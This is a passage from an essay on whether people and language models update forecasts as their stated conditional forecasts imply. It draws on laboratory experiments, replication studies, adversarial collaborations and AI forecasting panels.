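The third experiment, with 60 students, was about the 1992 US presidential election. It is closer to real forecasting because nobody could work out the answer by counting. The experimenter looked up a swing state on an election website and showed the learners whether Bill Clinton had won it. Learners then gave the probability that he had the same result in a second state. Supposers answered the same question while supposing that he had won or lost the first state, and a control group estimated the probability for the second state alone.

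The average was 51% in the control group, 53% among the supposers and 64% among the learners. In the states used, the two results matched 60% of the time, so the learners were roughly right on average, while the supposers answered almost as if nobody had mentioned the first state. If one person had given these three figures, their implied update would be 2 points, their actual change 13 points and their update ratio 6.5. That ratio is very unreliable, because the 2 points could easily be due to chance, but it is clearly above 1.

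Some of the learners' extra movement may be a proper response to extra evidence. They saw a real result on each of five trials, so by the last trial they knew how Clinton had done in five swing states, while supposers had only imagined results. The card experiments don't have this problem, because every deck was separate.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who suppose an event cannot imagine what it would be like to really believe it had happened. They ask, for example, whether you could say in advance what else you would believe if lions turned up in your neighbourhood. If they are right, stated conditionals should be least reliable for the most startling cruxes, which are often the ones researchers care about most.

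### Bags of coloured balls

In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) ran a more precise test with 450 online participants in the UK, who were paid partly for accuracy. A computer picked one of two bags with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and estimated the probability that the ball came from bag A. They did this ten times, with different bags each time.

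Aina and colleagues split the participants into three groups of 150. One group saw the colour of the ball and then gave a probability. Another gave two probabilities on the same screen before seeing the ball, one assuming it was blue and one assuming it was orange. The third group also answered before seeing the ball, but for only one colour.

People who had seen the ball came closest to Bayes' rule, missing it by 7.2 percentage points on average. People who answered for both colours missed by 2.4 points more, and people who answered for a single imagined colour missed by 4 points more. Before the experiment, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists to predict how the first two groups would compare. More than a third expected the people who answered for both colours to be more accurate, most of the others expected no difference, and only one correctly expected them to be less accurate.

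The direction of the errors matters more for cruxes. Aina and colleagues raise the strength of the evidence to a power α:

reported odds = (P(colour if bag A) / P(colour if bag B))^α

Bayes' rule gives α = 1, and a lower value means people treat the evidence as weaker than it is. The estimated α was 0.76 for people who saw the ball, 0.70 for those who answered for both colours and 0.63 for those who imagined one colour. Only the 0.63 estimate differs reliably from 0.76.

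Suppose bag A is 85% blue, bag B is 15% blue, and the two are equally likely to be chosen. After a blue ball is drawn, the correct probability of bag A is 85%. If a person's α is 0.63 when they state their answer in advance and 0.76 once they see the ball, they would say 75% in advance and 79% afterwards. They would therefore move 29 points from 50% after predicting a move of 25. Measured in log-odds, the update ratio is 0.76/0.63, or about 1.2. That is a much smaller overshoot than the election experiment suggests, and I trust it more because the sample is larger and the correct answer is known exactly.

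The loss from imagining the ball also grew with the strength of the evidence, so researchers who choose cruxes with the largest stated effects would be choosing the kind of question where people's conditional forecasts fall furthest short.

#### Would asking for both conditionals help?

The 2023 project on AI cruxes, with worried and sceptical forecasters, asked people for their forecast if a crux happened and calculated their forecast if it didn't. That resembles asking people to imagine a single colour, which was the least accurate method in this experiment. The obvious remedy is to ask for both forecasts side by side.

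When the two colours were equally informative, answering for both helped, and people who did so were about as accurate as people who had seen the ball. When one colour was more informative, answering for both gave no benefit, and the error was 3.3 points larger than for people who had seen the ball. In about 14% of those cases, participants gave answers that would have been consistent only if the colours had been equally informative.

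Cruxes are usually lopsided. The illustrative forecaster who starts at 25% and goes to 6.2% after a yes or 29.7% after a no moves almost seven times as far in log-odds after the yes, so asking for both figures might not make either more accurate.

Asking forecasters for both conditionals would probably make their answers more coherent. People who break the averaging rule badly give two conditionals that are both above or both below their starting point. Aina and colleagues found this in 14% of cases among people who imagined one colour at a time, 8% among those who answered for both and 6% among those who saw the ball. When the same problem was repeated in disguise, the answers of people who imagined a single colour were also about 7 points further apart than those of people who saw the ball. Noise like this flattens the fitted line described in the first section, which hides some of the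 overshoot we would expect from the same experiment.

### When supposing and learning ought to differ

The experiments treat any gap between supposing and learning as an error. Philosophers have argued that the two follow different rules, and some gaps are legitimate. Arló Costa's *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition* repeats an example that the philosopher James Joyce uses. If you learned that Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, you would conclude that somebody else did, because the play exists. If you instead supposed that he had never written it, you would conclude that the play would not exist.

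*Four Approaches to Supposition*, by Eva, Shear and Fitelson, distinguishes supposing in the indicative mood ("if Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*") from supposing in the subjunctive mood ("if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*"). The two can call for different answers, both of them right. Only indicative supposing should lead to the same opinion as learning that the supposition is true. A researcher who asks what a forecaster would think if some AI capability "had been" invented may therefore get a sensible answer that was not meant to predict the later forecast.

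Arló Costa also points out that you can reject evidence but not a supposition. If the 25% forecaster reads that the crux has happened but thinks there is a 20% chance that the report is wrong, their new forecast should be 0.8 × 6.2 + 0.2 × 29.7 = 10.9%, which is only 75% of the way from 25% to their stated 6.2%. Written resolution criteria remove some of this doubt, though a forecaster may still distrust whoever applies them.

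### How language models revise a forecast after news

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, allow a cleaner test than people do. A researcher can ask one copy of a model for a conditional forecast and show the outcome to another copy that has no memory of the first answer. Repeating both steps a hundred times would average out most of the noise. Published studies have so far examined the two steps separately.

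Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, studied how models react to news. Their test, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each made up of a yes-or-no question and a later news item. The questions come from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. The test records a model's confidence for the day the question opened, and again for the day of the news, after the model is shown the headline. Yuan and colleagues compare the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. They do not collect forecasts conditional on the news before showing it to the model.

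Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but move far too little. I think the evidence that they get the direction right is weaker than this wording suggests. The best model matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) 35% of the time, and random guessing would match it 33% of the time. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether the news should push the forecast up, down or neither, the best model's score rose to 49%. Models may therefore be better at identifying which way the evidence points than their probabilities suggest.

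The size of the models' changes is measured with squared errors, which increase whether a model moves too little or too much. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so the smallest change they could report was about 10 percentage points. If the crowd moved by 3 points, a model whose estimate moved by the same amount could report only no change or too large a change.

The crowd also had the advantage of having seen all the news since the question opened, while the model saw one headline in the main test. But when Yuan and colleagues gave models the whole series of headlines, the two larger models became less accurate about the direction. Including the crowd's own forecast in the prompt brought no measurable improvement. These results make it harder to attribute the shortfall to missing information alone.

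All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and far less capable than the leading systems of 2026. Yuan and colleagues warn against generalising. Their result is modest evidence that a small model would have an update ratio below 1 if its stated conditionals resembled the crowd's actual moves.

Some models can also overreact to news. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding news improves models' forecasts in some subjects and harms them in others. The harm comes partly from giving rumours too much weight and favouring the most recent information. Another cause is definition drift, in which the meaning of the question's terms seems to shift, which we would call reinterpretation in a human forecaster.

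### Can models answer conditional questions?

The main evidence for the other half of the test is second-hand. In a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute. He writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the institute had tested whether this skill carried over to conditional questions. The models of the time did significantly worse on them and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional was.

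The post gives no scores, and "worse" could mean that the models' conditional forecasts were too timid or too extreme. The models are also a year out of date. The institute's experts told Alexander that they expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models get smarter. They would not guess whether current models are better at it than an average smart person, but thought them still worse than top superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments.

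The problem may be that models don't work out what a supposition implies. When Alexander asked in the post what would happen if you told a model to pretend that it agreed with people who expect very fast AI progress, the experts said that this doesn't work, because the model just raises its estimates on every question about AI. The students supposing a card made a similar mistake, changing their estimates by a standard amount however strong the evidence was.

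A model that does well on ordinary questions may still have this problem. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models gave worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster than linearly and carry a risk of sudden change, a pattern common in finance and epidemics. They did not test conditional forecasts, but AI progress may well follow the same pattern.

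#### Testing conditionals in a strategy game

The institute's planned tests use Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the set-up, in which a model reads a report on the state of a game and answers questions about its future. The program then continues the game and scores the answers. It can also create pairs of worlds that differ by one deliberate change.

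In the game, unlike in any study of real cruxes, researchers can find out the true conditional probability. If they continue a saved game 1,000 times, a certain city might fall in 200 of the continuations, and its owner might go on to win 50 of those. The correct forecast of a win, given that the city falls, would then be 25%. They could also load the saved game again, take the city away from its owner and let the program continue. The owner might now win 40% of the time, because in the earlier runs the city mostly fell when its owner was already losing. The answer to the conditional question is 25%, while the 40% reflects the effect of losing the city.

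The same games could test whether a model follows its own crux. Researchers would ask for a conditional forecast, let the city fall, ask for a new forecast and compare both with the 25%. If the two forecasts differed, the researchers could see which was wrong, whereas for AI cruxes we can only see that they differ.

Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and conditional forecasting could be similar in Freeciv and in the real world, which seems a reasonable starting point. But a model playing Freeciv has no public record to defend, so we can't learn much from the game about Tetlock's seven defences.

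### The human results pull in opposite directions

The laboratory experiments predict that people will update more than their stated cruxes imply, and Tetlock's study predicts that they will update less. Both effects can occur at once. People who imagine an event poorly state too small an update beforehand, and people who defend a view make too small an update afterwards. The update ratio divides the actual update by the stated one, so the two errors can cancel out.

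Suppose the 25% forecaster says they would move to 6.2% if the crux happened, but a full reaction to the real event would take them to about 4.5%, a shift 1.2 times as large in log-odds. When the crux happens, they underreact by about a sixth and report 6.2%. Their update ratio is exactly 1, so an analyst would conclude that they followed their crux.

The ball experiment also gives a baseline for Tetlock's figures. He compared how far experts moved with how far Bayes' rule said they should, and people don't fully follow that rule even when they have nothing to defend. Aina and colleagues' participants saw the ball, knew the exact odds and still moved only about 76% as far as they should have in log-odds. The average fox moved about 60% of the prescribed distance, not far below that. Ordinary caution about evidence could explain much of the foxes' shortfall, but it can't explain why hedgehogs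 moved only 19%.

Forecasters who name AI cruxes state for themselves what their forecast would be if a crux resolved a given way, so that figure already reflects their ordinary caution. I therefore expect their update ratios to be higher than those of Tetlock's experts, even if they are just as defensive.

A forecasting panel could separate the two errors by randomly assigning half its members to state conditional forecasts for a crux and the other half to give only their ordinary forecast. Everyone would forecast again once the crux resolved. If the people who never stated a conditional moved further than the others had said they would, the stated changes were too small. The panel should also include people with no public position on AI, because a gap between them and the committed forecasters would be a sign of defensiveness.

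The split would also show whether writing down a conditional forecast changes the later one. Aina and colleagues gave the two kinds of task to different people, partly because a wish to look consistent might hide the difference between the tasks. The advice to show forecasters their written conditionals before they forecast again has the same problem, because some may repeat the old number.

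## Scientists after replications and jointly designed experiments

McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, ran a study much like the split panel suggested above. Psychologists said how strongly they believed certain published findings before and after large teams repeated the experiments. A randomly chosen group also said in advance how each possible result would change their belief. For that group, the study contains the stated conditional, the resolved question and the later belief from each person. It has no long-run forecast, because each belief concerned a single psychological effect that the repeated experiment tested directly.

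### Psychologists' predictions about their own beliefs

The 1,096 participants were graduate students or more senior psychologists. Each read summaries of up to three social-psychology studies from a pool of 35 that large teams were due to repeat. For each study, they gave the probability that the true effect was more than trivial, which McDiarmid defined as a difference of more than 0.1 standard deviations between the experiment's two groups.

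The prediction group then read the plan for the replication and said what their revised estimate would be after each of six imagined results. Twelve to 18 months later, everyone read the real result and answered again. McDiarmid reminded them of the original study but not of their own earlier answers, so nobody could copy a prediction.

McDiarmid also calculated what each person should have concluded from their own starting beliefs. Suppose a psychologist's best guess is an effect of 0.25, with an 85% chance that it exceeds 0.1. If these beliefs follow a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.145. The replication finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Each estimate's weight is one divided by the square of its standard deviation or standard error, so the replication gets a weight of 400 and the earlier belief about 48. The combined estimate is 0.07, and the chance that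 the effect exceeds 0.1 falls from 85% to 27%.

| | Average belief before | Average belief after | Prescribed by Bayes' rule | Share of the prescribed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence should lower confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% | 60% |
| Evidence should raise confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% | 41% |

The psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction, but by much less than Bayes' rule prescribed. The shares are rough because they come from group averages, and in log-odds they would be lower, at about 43% and 22%.

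McDiarmid expected people to update less than they predicted too, but they updated more. When the evidence went against an effect, people in the prediction group ended about 3 points lower than they had predicted. The average fall was 35 points, so their update ratio was about 1.1. When the evidence supported an effect, they ended about 11 points higher than predicted. They had predicted a rise of only a point or two, so the ratio for those cases is clearly above 1 but too unstable to use. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021), an announcement of the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, describes the psychologists as good at predicting how their beliefs would change, which fits the falls better than the rises.

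The updates the psychologists said they would make therefore already fell short of Bayes' rule. In their downward updates, they moved about 60% of the distance the rule prescribed, the same share as Tetlock's foxes. An analyst with only that figure might have called them stubborn, although they updated slightly more than they had said they would.

The gap may be larger for the rises because the psychologists had imagined only an effect size, such as 0.2, while the real summary also gave a confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data. With 2,350 participants, the number planned for one of the replications, an effect of 0.2 has an interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.28, so the effect is clearly above 0.1. If this is the reason, the psychologists made the same mistake as people in the ball experiment, who gave too little weight to evidence they only imagined.

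Attachment to a finding made little difference. Psychologists rated how much they wanted each finding to hold up, on a five-point scale. Among people who started with the same belief, those whose rating was one step higher were only about 2 points more confident after a replication that should have lowered their confidence. People who had believed strongly in an effect also did not become noticeably more critical of the replication's methods when its result went against their belief. But most participants were presumably judging other people's work and had no public forecast to defend, so Tetlock's experts might have behaved differently.

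Some of the results may make the participants look more open-minded than they are. Psychologists who read a replication of a study they had rated a year earlier could guess that the researcher wanted to see whether they would change their minds. Another 482 people completed the first stage but did not return for the second, and they may have been less willing to reconsider.

Other scientists have updated too much. *How do scientists update their beliefs?* (Protzko and Simons, 2019) describes a study of researchers who were running replications themselves and who gave their beliefs before collecting data, after seeing their own results and after seeing everyone's. A later abstract, on 214 of these scientists, concludes that they overadjusted. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the hypothesis fell sharply, and the size of the measured effect had little influence.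 They seem to have treated statistical significance as deciding whether the hypothesis was true, whereas McDiarmid's participants had to translate a measured effect into a probability. The two groups faced different questions, so neither result gives a general rate at which scientists update.

### Rivals who agree on a test

In McDiarmid's study, somebody else had designed the evidence, so participants could doubt that it was a fair test. Adversarial collaboration tries to settle that doubt in advance by having researchers with opposing theories design an experiment together and agree on what each theory predicts. They often appoint a neutral arbiter and usually publish the results jointly. The 2023 project on AI cruxes applied this method to forecasters.

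In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether either side had changed its views. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects. The 29 who replied represented 13 projects and included three arbiters. Isch and colleagues sorted the answers into three groups.

- About 34% reported a change of belief. One scholar had discovered that a choice in their own analysis was partly responsible for the contradiction between the two sides' results. Others thought that both sides had moved towards a middle ground.
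- About 24% reported no change. They said that the data had supported their hypothesis all along or that the results were inconclusive.
- About 41% gave a complicated answer. Some said that the experiments had shown when each theory holds, so neither side had been simply wrong. One rejected the question because scientists' prior beliefs, in their view, don't matter to science.

We can't tell from these percentages how many scientists changed their own minds. A respondent could answer yes because their adversary had changed position, and several respondents could be describing the same project. Isch and colleagues also didn't measure beliefs before the experiments, so the answers depend on memory. A scientist who remembers their earlier view as closer to their current one than it was, as Tetlock's experts tended to, would underestimate how much they had changed their mind.

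No respondent said that the results favoured the opponent's theory more than their own, while five complained that the adversary had not changed their views enough. If the collaborations had produced a mixture of wins and losses, and people had judged them impartially, some respondents should have admitted to losing. Isch and colleagues suggest that people whose theories did badly may have ignored the survey, or that people may interpret even a jointly designed experiment in their own favour. All the respondents had also finished or nearly finished their collaborations, so the sample leaves out those that broke down.

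An arbiter of several collaborations offered the kinder explanation that the results had not justified a complete change of mind by anyone. Both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand and turned out to be partly right. If so, small changes would be correct, but checking this requires knowing how far the scientists had said they would move. One participant advised being "meticulous about notes, predictions, beliefs, conditional beliefs and write everything down!"

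### Two theories of consciousness

One of the projects that Isch and colleagues contacted, run by the Cogitate Consortium, compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, and its proponents think the right kind of network is mostly at the back of the brain.

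*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers outside both camps recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. Proponents of both theories had agreed beforehand on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing.

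| | IIT predicted | GNWT predicted | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | Mainly at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | The prefrontal cortex holds it too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but the direction a face was turned showed up reliably only at the back |
| How the brain keeps an image in mind | Activity at the back for as long as the image is visible | Prefrontal bursts when the image appears and when it disappears | Lasting activity at some electrodes at the back, and a prefrontal burst only when the image appeared |
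| How areas connect | Lasting synchrony between areas at the back | Brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex | The agreed measure supported neither, though an exploratory one found brief prefrontal connections |

The clearest failures were the absence of the synchrony IIT predicted and of the burst of activity GNWT predicted when an image disappeared. Ferrante and colleagues refused to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. The tests that the theories passed were also easy to pass. For example, IIT passed the test of how the brain keeps an image in mind because a lasting signal for any one feature of the image was enough, although the signal for a face's direction faded after half a second.

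IIT's proponents wrote their own reading for the paper's supplement. They argued that the results supported their overall claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. For this they relied partly on the prediction about where the brain holds what a person sees, which the agreed plan had classed as non-critical for IIT. They accepted that the evidence had not confirmed lasting synchrony, but argued that the following might explain the failure:

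- Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered to their prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.
- The analysis had included electrodes that the agreed plan would have left out.
- They may have predicted synchrony at the wrong frequency.
- Small eye movements may have shifted the image, so that different brain cells took over the work.

The point about electrodes is strong, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge the sparse sampling. They also report that a stricter choice of electrodes gave similar results, which weakens the point about the analysis. Changing the frequency doesn't make the prediction correct either, because the synchrony was predicted to last as long as the experience, and the low-frequency synchrony in the data lasted less than 0.75 seconds. The suggestion about eye movements could be right, and new recordings could test it.

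*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on measuring consciousness, reports that GNWT's proponents have also published their own interpretation. It is harder for them to blame the instruments, because the electrodes picked up responses in visual areas when the image disappeared and strong responses in the prefrontal cortex when the same image appeared. A defender could instead ask whether people consciously noticed each return to the blank screen while they were looking for targets. Ferrante and colleagues used a surprise memory test to check that people had been conscious of the images, but this doesn't show that they noticed when an image disappeared.

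### Giving up an assumption instead of the theory

A theory rarely predicts anything without auxiliary assumptions, the other things that must be true for the prediction to follow, such as the electrodes being in the right place. A failed prediction therefore shows that the theory or at least one assumption is false, but not which. Ferrante and colleagues accept that this applies to their own experiment. Both theories have a mathematical or computational core that is hard to test directly, so the experiment tested claims about where and how the brain carries it out. They note that theorists could change those claims and keep the core.

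Scientists are sometimes right to blame an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and they found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation for Mercury's odd orbit, but the planet they proposed did not exist, and Einstein's new theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit.

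When a predicted signal doesn't appear, probability theory can be used to work out how much confidence to lose in the theory and how much in the instruments. Suppose a theorist is 80% sure of a theory and, independently, 60% sure that the instruments can detect the signal it predicts. If the signal appears exactly when the theory is true and the instruments work, there is a 48% chance of seeing it. The other 52% includes a 32% chance that the theory is true but the instruments failed, and a 12% chance that the instruments work but the theory is false. If no signal appears, confidence in the theory should therefore fall to 32/52, or about 62%, and confidence in the instruments to 12/52, or about 23%.

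If the theorist had been 95% sure of the instruments, the same missing signal should have cut their confidence in the theory to about 17%. A theorist who gives that 95% beforehand but still reports 62% confidence in the theory afterwards has in effect reinterpreted the result by lowering their trust in the instruments to 60%. Readers can detect this because the theorist stated the 95% before the experiment.

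Forecasters who state a conditional could likewise write down which assumptions connect the crux to their long-run forecast, and how sure they are of each. Someone forecasting AI might assume, for example, that behaviour in a laboratory test carries over to ordinary use. If they give that assumption a 60% chance in advance, it is reasonable for them to update only a little later, but their stated conditional should also have implied a small update.

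Testing the assumption at the same time is better still. One of the original studies in McDiarmid's pool had found that Americans, more than people in Hong Kong, expected a rich person to live further north on a map of an imaginary city. The original researchers warned before the replication that a map on an upright screen might interfere, because people associate "up" with "good". The replication team therefore had some participants at eight sites use a tablet lying flat on a table, like the original paper map. If the effect failed to appear on the tablets too, upright screens could not be the reason.

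IIT's proponents have suggested testing their explanation for the missing synchrony in monkeys, where researchers can place electrodes more densely. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include proponents of both theories, sets out such experiments for non-human primates and mice. Suppose the theorist who is down to 62% is 95% sure that the new recordings would detect lasting synchrony if it were there. If it fails to appear again, their confidence should fall to about 7%.

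## Two forecasting panels on AI: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked two panels to forecast both near-term events in AI and its long-run consequences, some as far off as 2100. Dozens of near-term questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have resolved, but the institute does not seem to have published any new long-run forecasts from the participants. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, have answered one long-run question twice, but the institute has not published any forecasts they made beforehand of how near-term events would change their answer. Neither panel's published forecasts are yet enough to calculate an update ratio.

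### A four-month debate that moved few people

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They completed four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The 172 questions covered threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some would resolve within two years, and others concerned human extinction by 2100.

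The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. The paper notes that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. It makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. That explanation fits another finding, that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

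The debate is weak evidence about cruxes, though, because the participants were reacting to arguments rather than events. Many had probably heard the other side's case before June 2022. Someone who learns nothing new from an argument has no reason to change their forecast, but might still change it a lot if a crux came true.

### The plan to ask the participants again

After the tournament, Avital Morris and the institute's staff said they wanted to ask participants to revise their long-run forecasts in light of how the short-run questions resolved. For example, if spending on AI research by 2024 exceeded a forecaster's prediction, would that forecaster see more danger from AI?

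Many of those questions have resolved. The institute published its findings in September 2025, but they cover only the accuracy of the 2022 forecasts. No revised long-run forecasts seem to have appeared.

If the institute carried out the plan now, the results would be hard to interpret. Participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so any change would reflect four years of AI news as well as the answers to particular questions. The plan also did not include asking forecasters in advance how far each answer would move them. Morris and the institute did want opposing camps in future collaborations to agree beforehand on which cruxes would move their forecasts, as in the 2023 project on AI cruxes.

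They also concluded that some of the short-run questions had failed as early warnings. Experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about the long-run risks but gave similar answers to many short-run questions, so the outcomes could not show which group was right. Such questions can still test whether people update. Suppose a worried forecaster and a sceptic both give an event a 10% chance. If it happened, the worried forecaster would raise their estimate of the long-run risk from 25% to 50%, and the sceptic would go from 1% to 5%. The event can't settle their dispute, since both thought it equally likely, but if it happens, anyone can check whether they make the changes they committed to.

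### What the resolved questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to four outcomes that surprised them. Three are scores on benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

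| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Times likelier according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column works like one of Tetlock's reputational bets. After any one of these outcomes, an onlooker who began undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should have favoured the experts' view by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that counts the same evidence several times, because the rapid improvement of AI models underlies all four results. The ratios also concern how fast AI would improve, so they provide little evidence about which group is right about its dangers.

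By contrast, the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen.

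### Why the accuracy study can't show who updated

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their forecasts of each of the long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust.

This correlation doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, because both the short-run and long-run forecasts date from 2022. The study uses the outcomes only to grade the short-run forecasts, then compares those grades with the long-run forecasts. The correlation would be the same whether participants had since revised their long-run forecasts exactly as the news warranted or had not revised them at all.

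The correlation is also a rough guide to whose long-run forecast of AI risk to trust, because the accuracy score combines several subjects. A forecaster who expected all technologies to advance slowly would have done well on hydrogen and badly on AI, and those results would partly cancel out.

The institute could still use the study to look for updating. It could ask all participants for a new forecast of AI risk and check whether those who had given the AI results the lowest probabilities moved furthest. This would be a weaker test than one with stated conditional forecasts, because a surprised forecaster may never have thought that benchmark scores had much bearing on the risk. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which leaves time to collect conditional forecasts for them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists; superforecasters gave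 this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A panel that answers the same question again

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's newer project, a panel of 339 experts that includes computer scientists, economists, and people who work in AI companies and on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel, known as LEAP, has been surveyed in roughly monthly waves since June 2025 and is due to continue for at least three years. Each question has written resolution criteria, and the institute ties part of the members' pay to their accuracy. Members don't debate in teams, because debate resolved little in the 2022 tournament.

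Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat earlier questions, partly to learn how progress on benchmarks, or a lack of it, changes people's views of the long-run effects of AI. Earlier surveys could not follow individuals over time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of researchers, put the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task at 2047, compared with 2061 in an earlier survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress or continuing a habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The review suggests that LEAP may help to separate genuine updating from noise and to identify the experts who update most appropriately. Repeated forecasts can partly separate updating from noise, but identifying those experts also requires a standard for how far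 each one should have moved.

LEAP plans to search for cruxes, but Murphy and colleagues use the word differently, to mean near-term questions on which rival schools of thought give very different forecasts, so that the answer favours one school. Two schools may disagree sharply about next year's benchmark scores even though the scores would not change either school's view of 2040.

### AI's impact by 2040, asked twice

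In the summer of 2025, LEAP members forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at Level 7, as a "technology of the decade", electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9, and the rise of humans at Level 10. Members divided 100% probability among the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's average level. The institute repeated the question in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

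| Average level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. If these percentages refer to the 264 participants, about 40 rose and 29 fell by that much. Chance alone could easily produce that split, although the averages also reflect many smaller changes.

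Some of the large moves are probably noise. A member whose forecast fell by a whole level during nine months of rapid AI progress may have changed their mind, or may have read the scale differently the second time. Asking some members the question twice within a month would help separate the two. The institute could also apply Augenblick and Rabin's test to the probabilities that members gave for Level 9 or above, though that test can't detect people who change their forecasts too little.

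The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were more surprised by AI progress than the experts were, so their larger change would make sense if the same was true in LEAP. They may also simply have moved towards the experts, because the institute publishes the panel's results and members can compare their forecasts with everyone else's.

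### The near-term forecasts that events overtook

The long-run forecasts moved a little, but some of the panel's near-term forecasts were quickly out of date. In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, members forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

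This apparent gain of five years of expected progress in a few weeks is less dramatic in light of a reader's comment under the post. The set contained only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, and the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. The experts underestimated progress, but the benchmark is too small to show precisely by how much.

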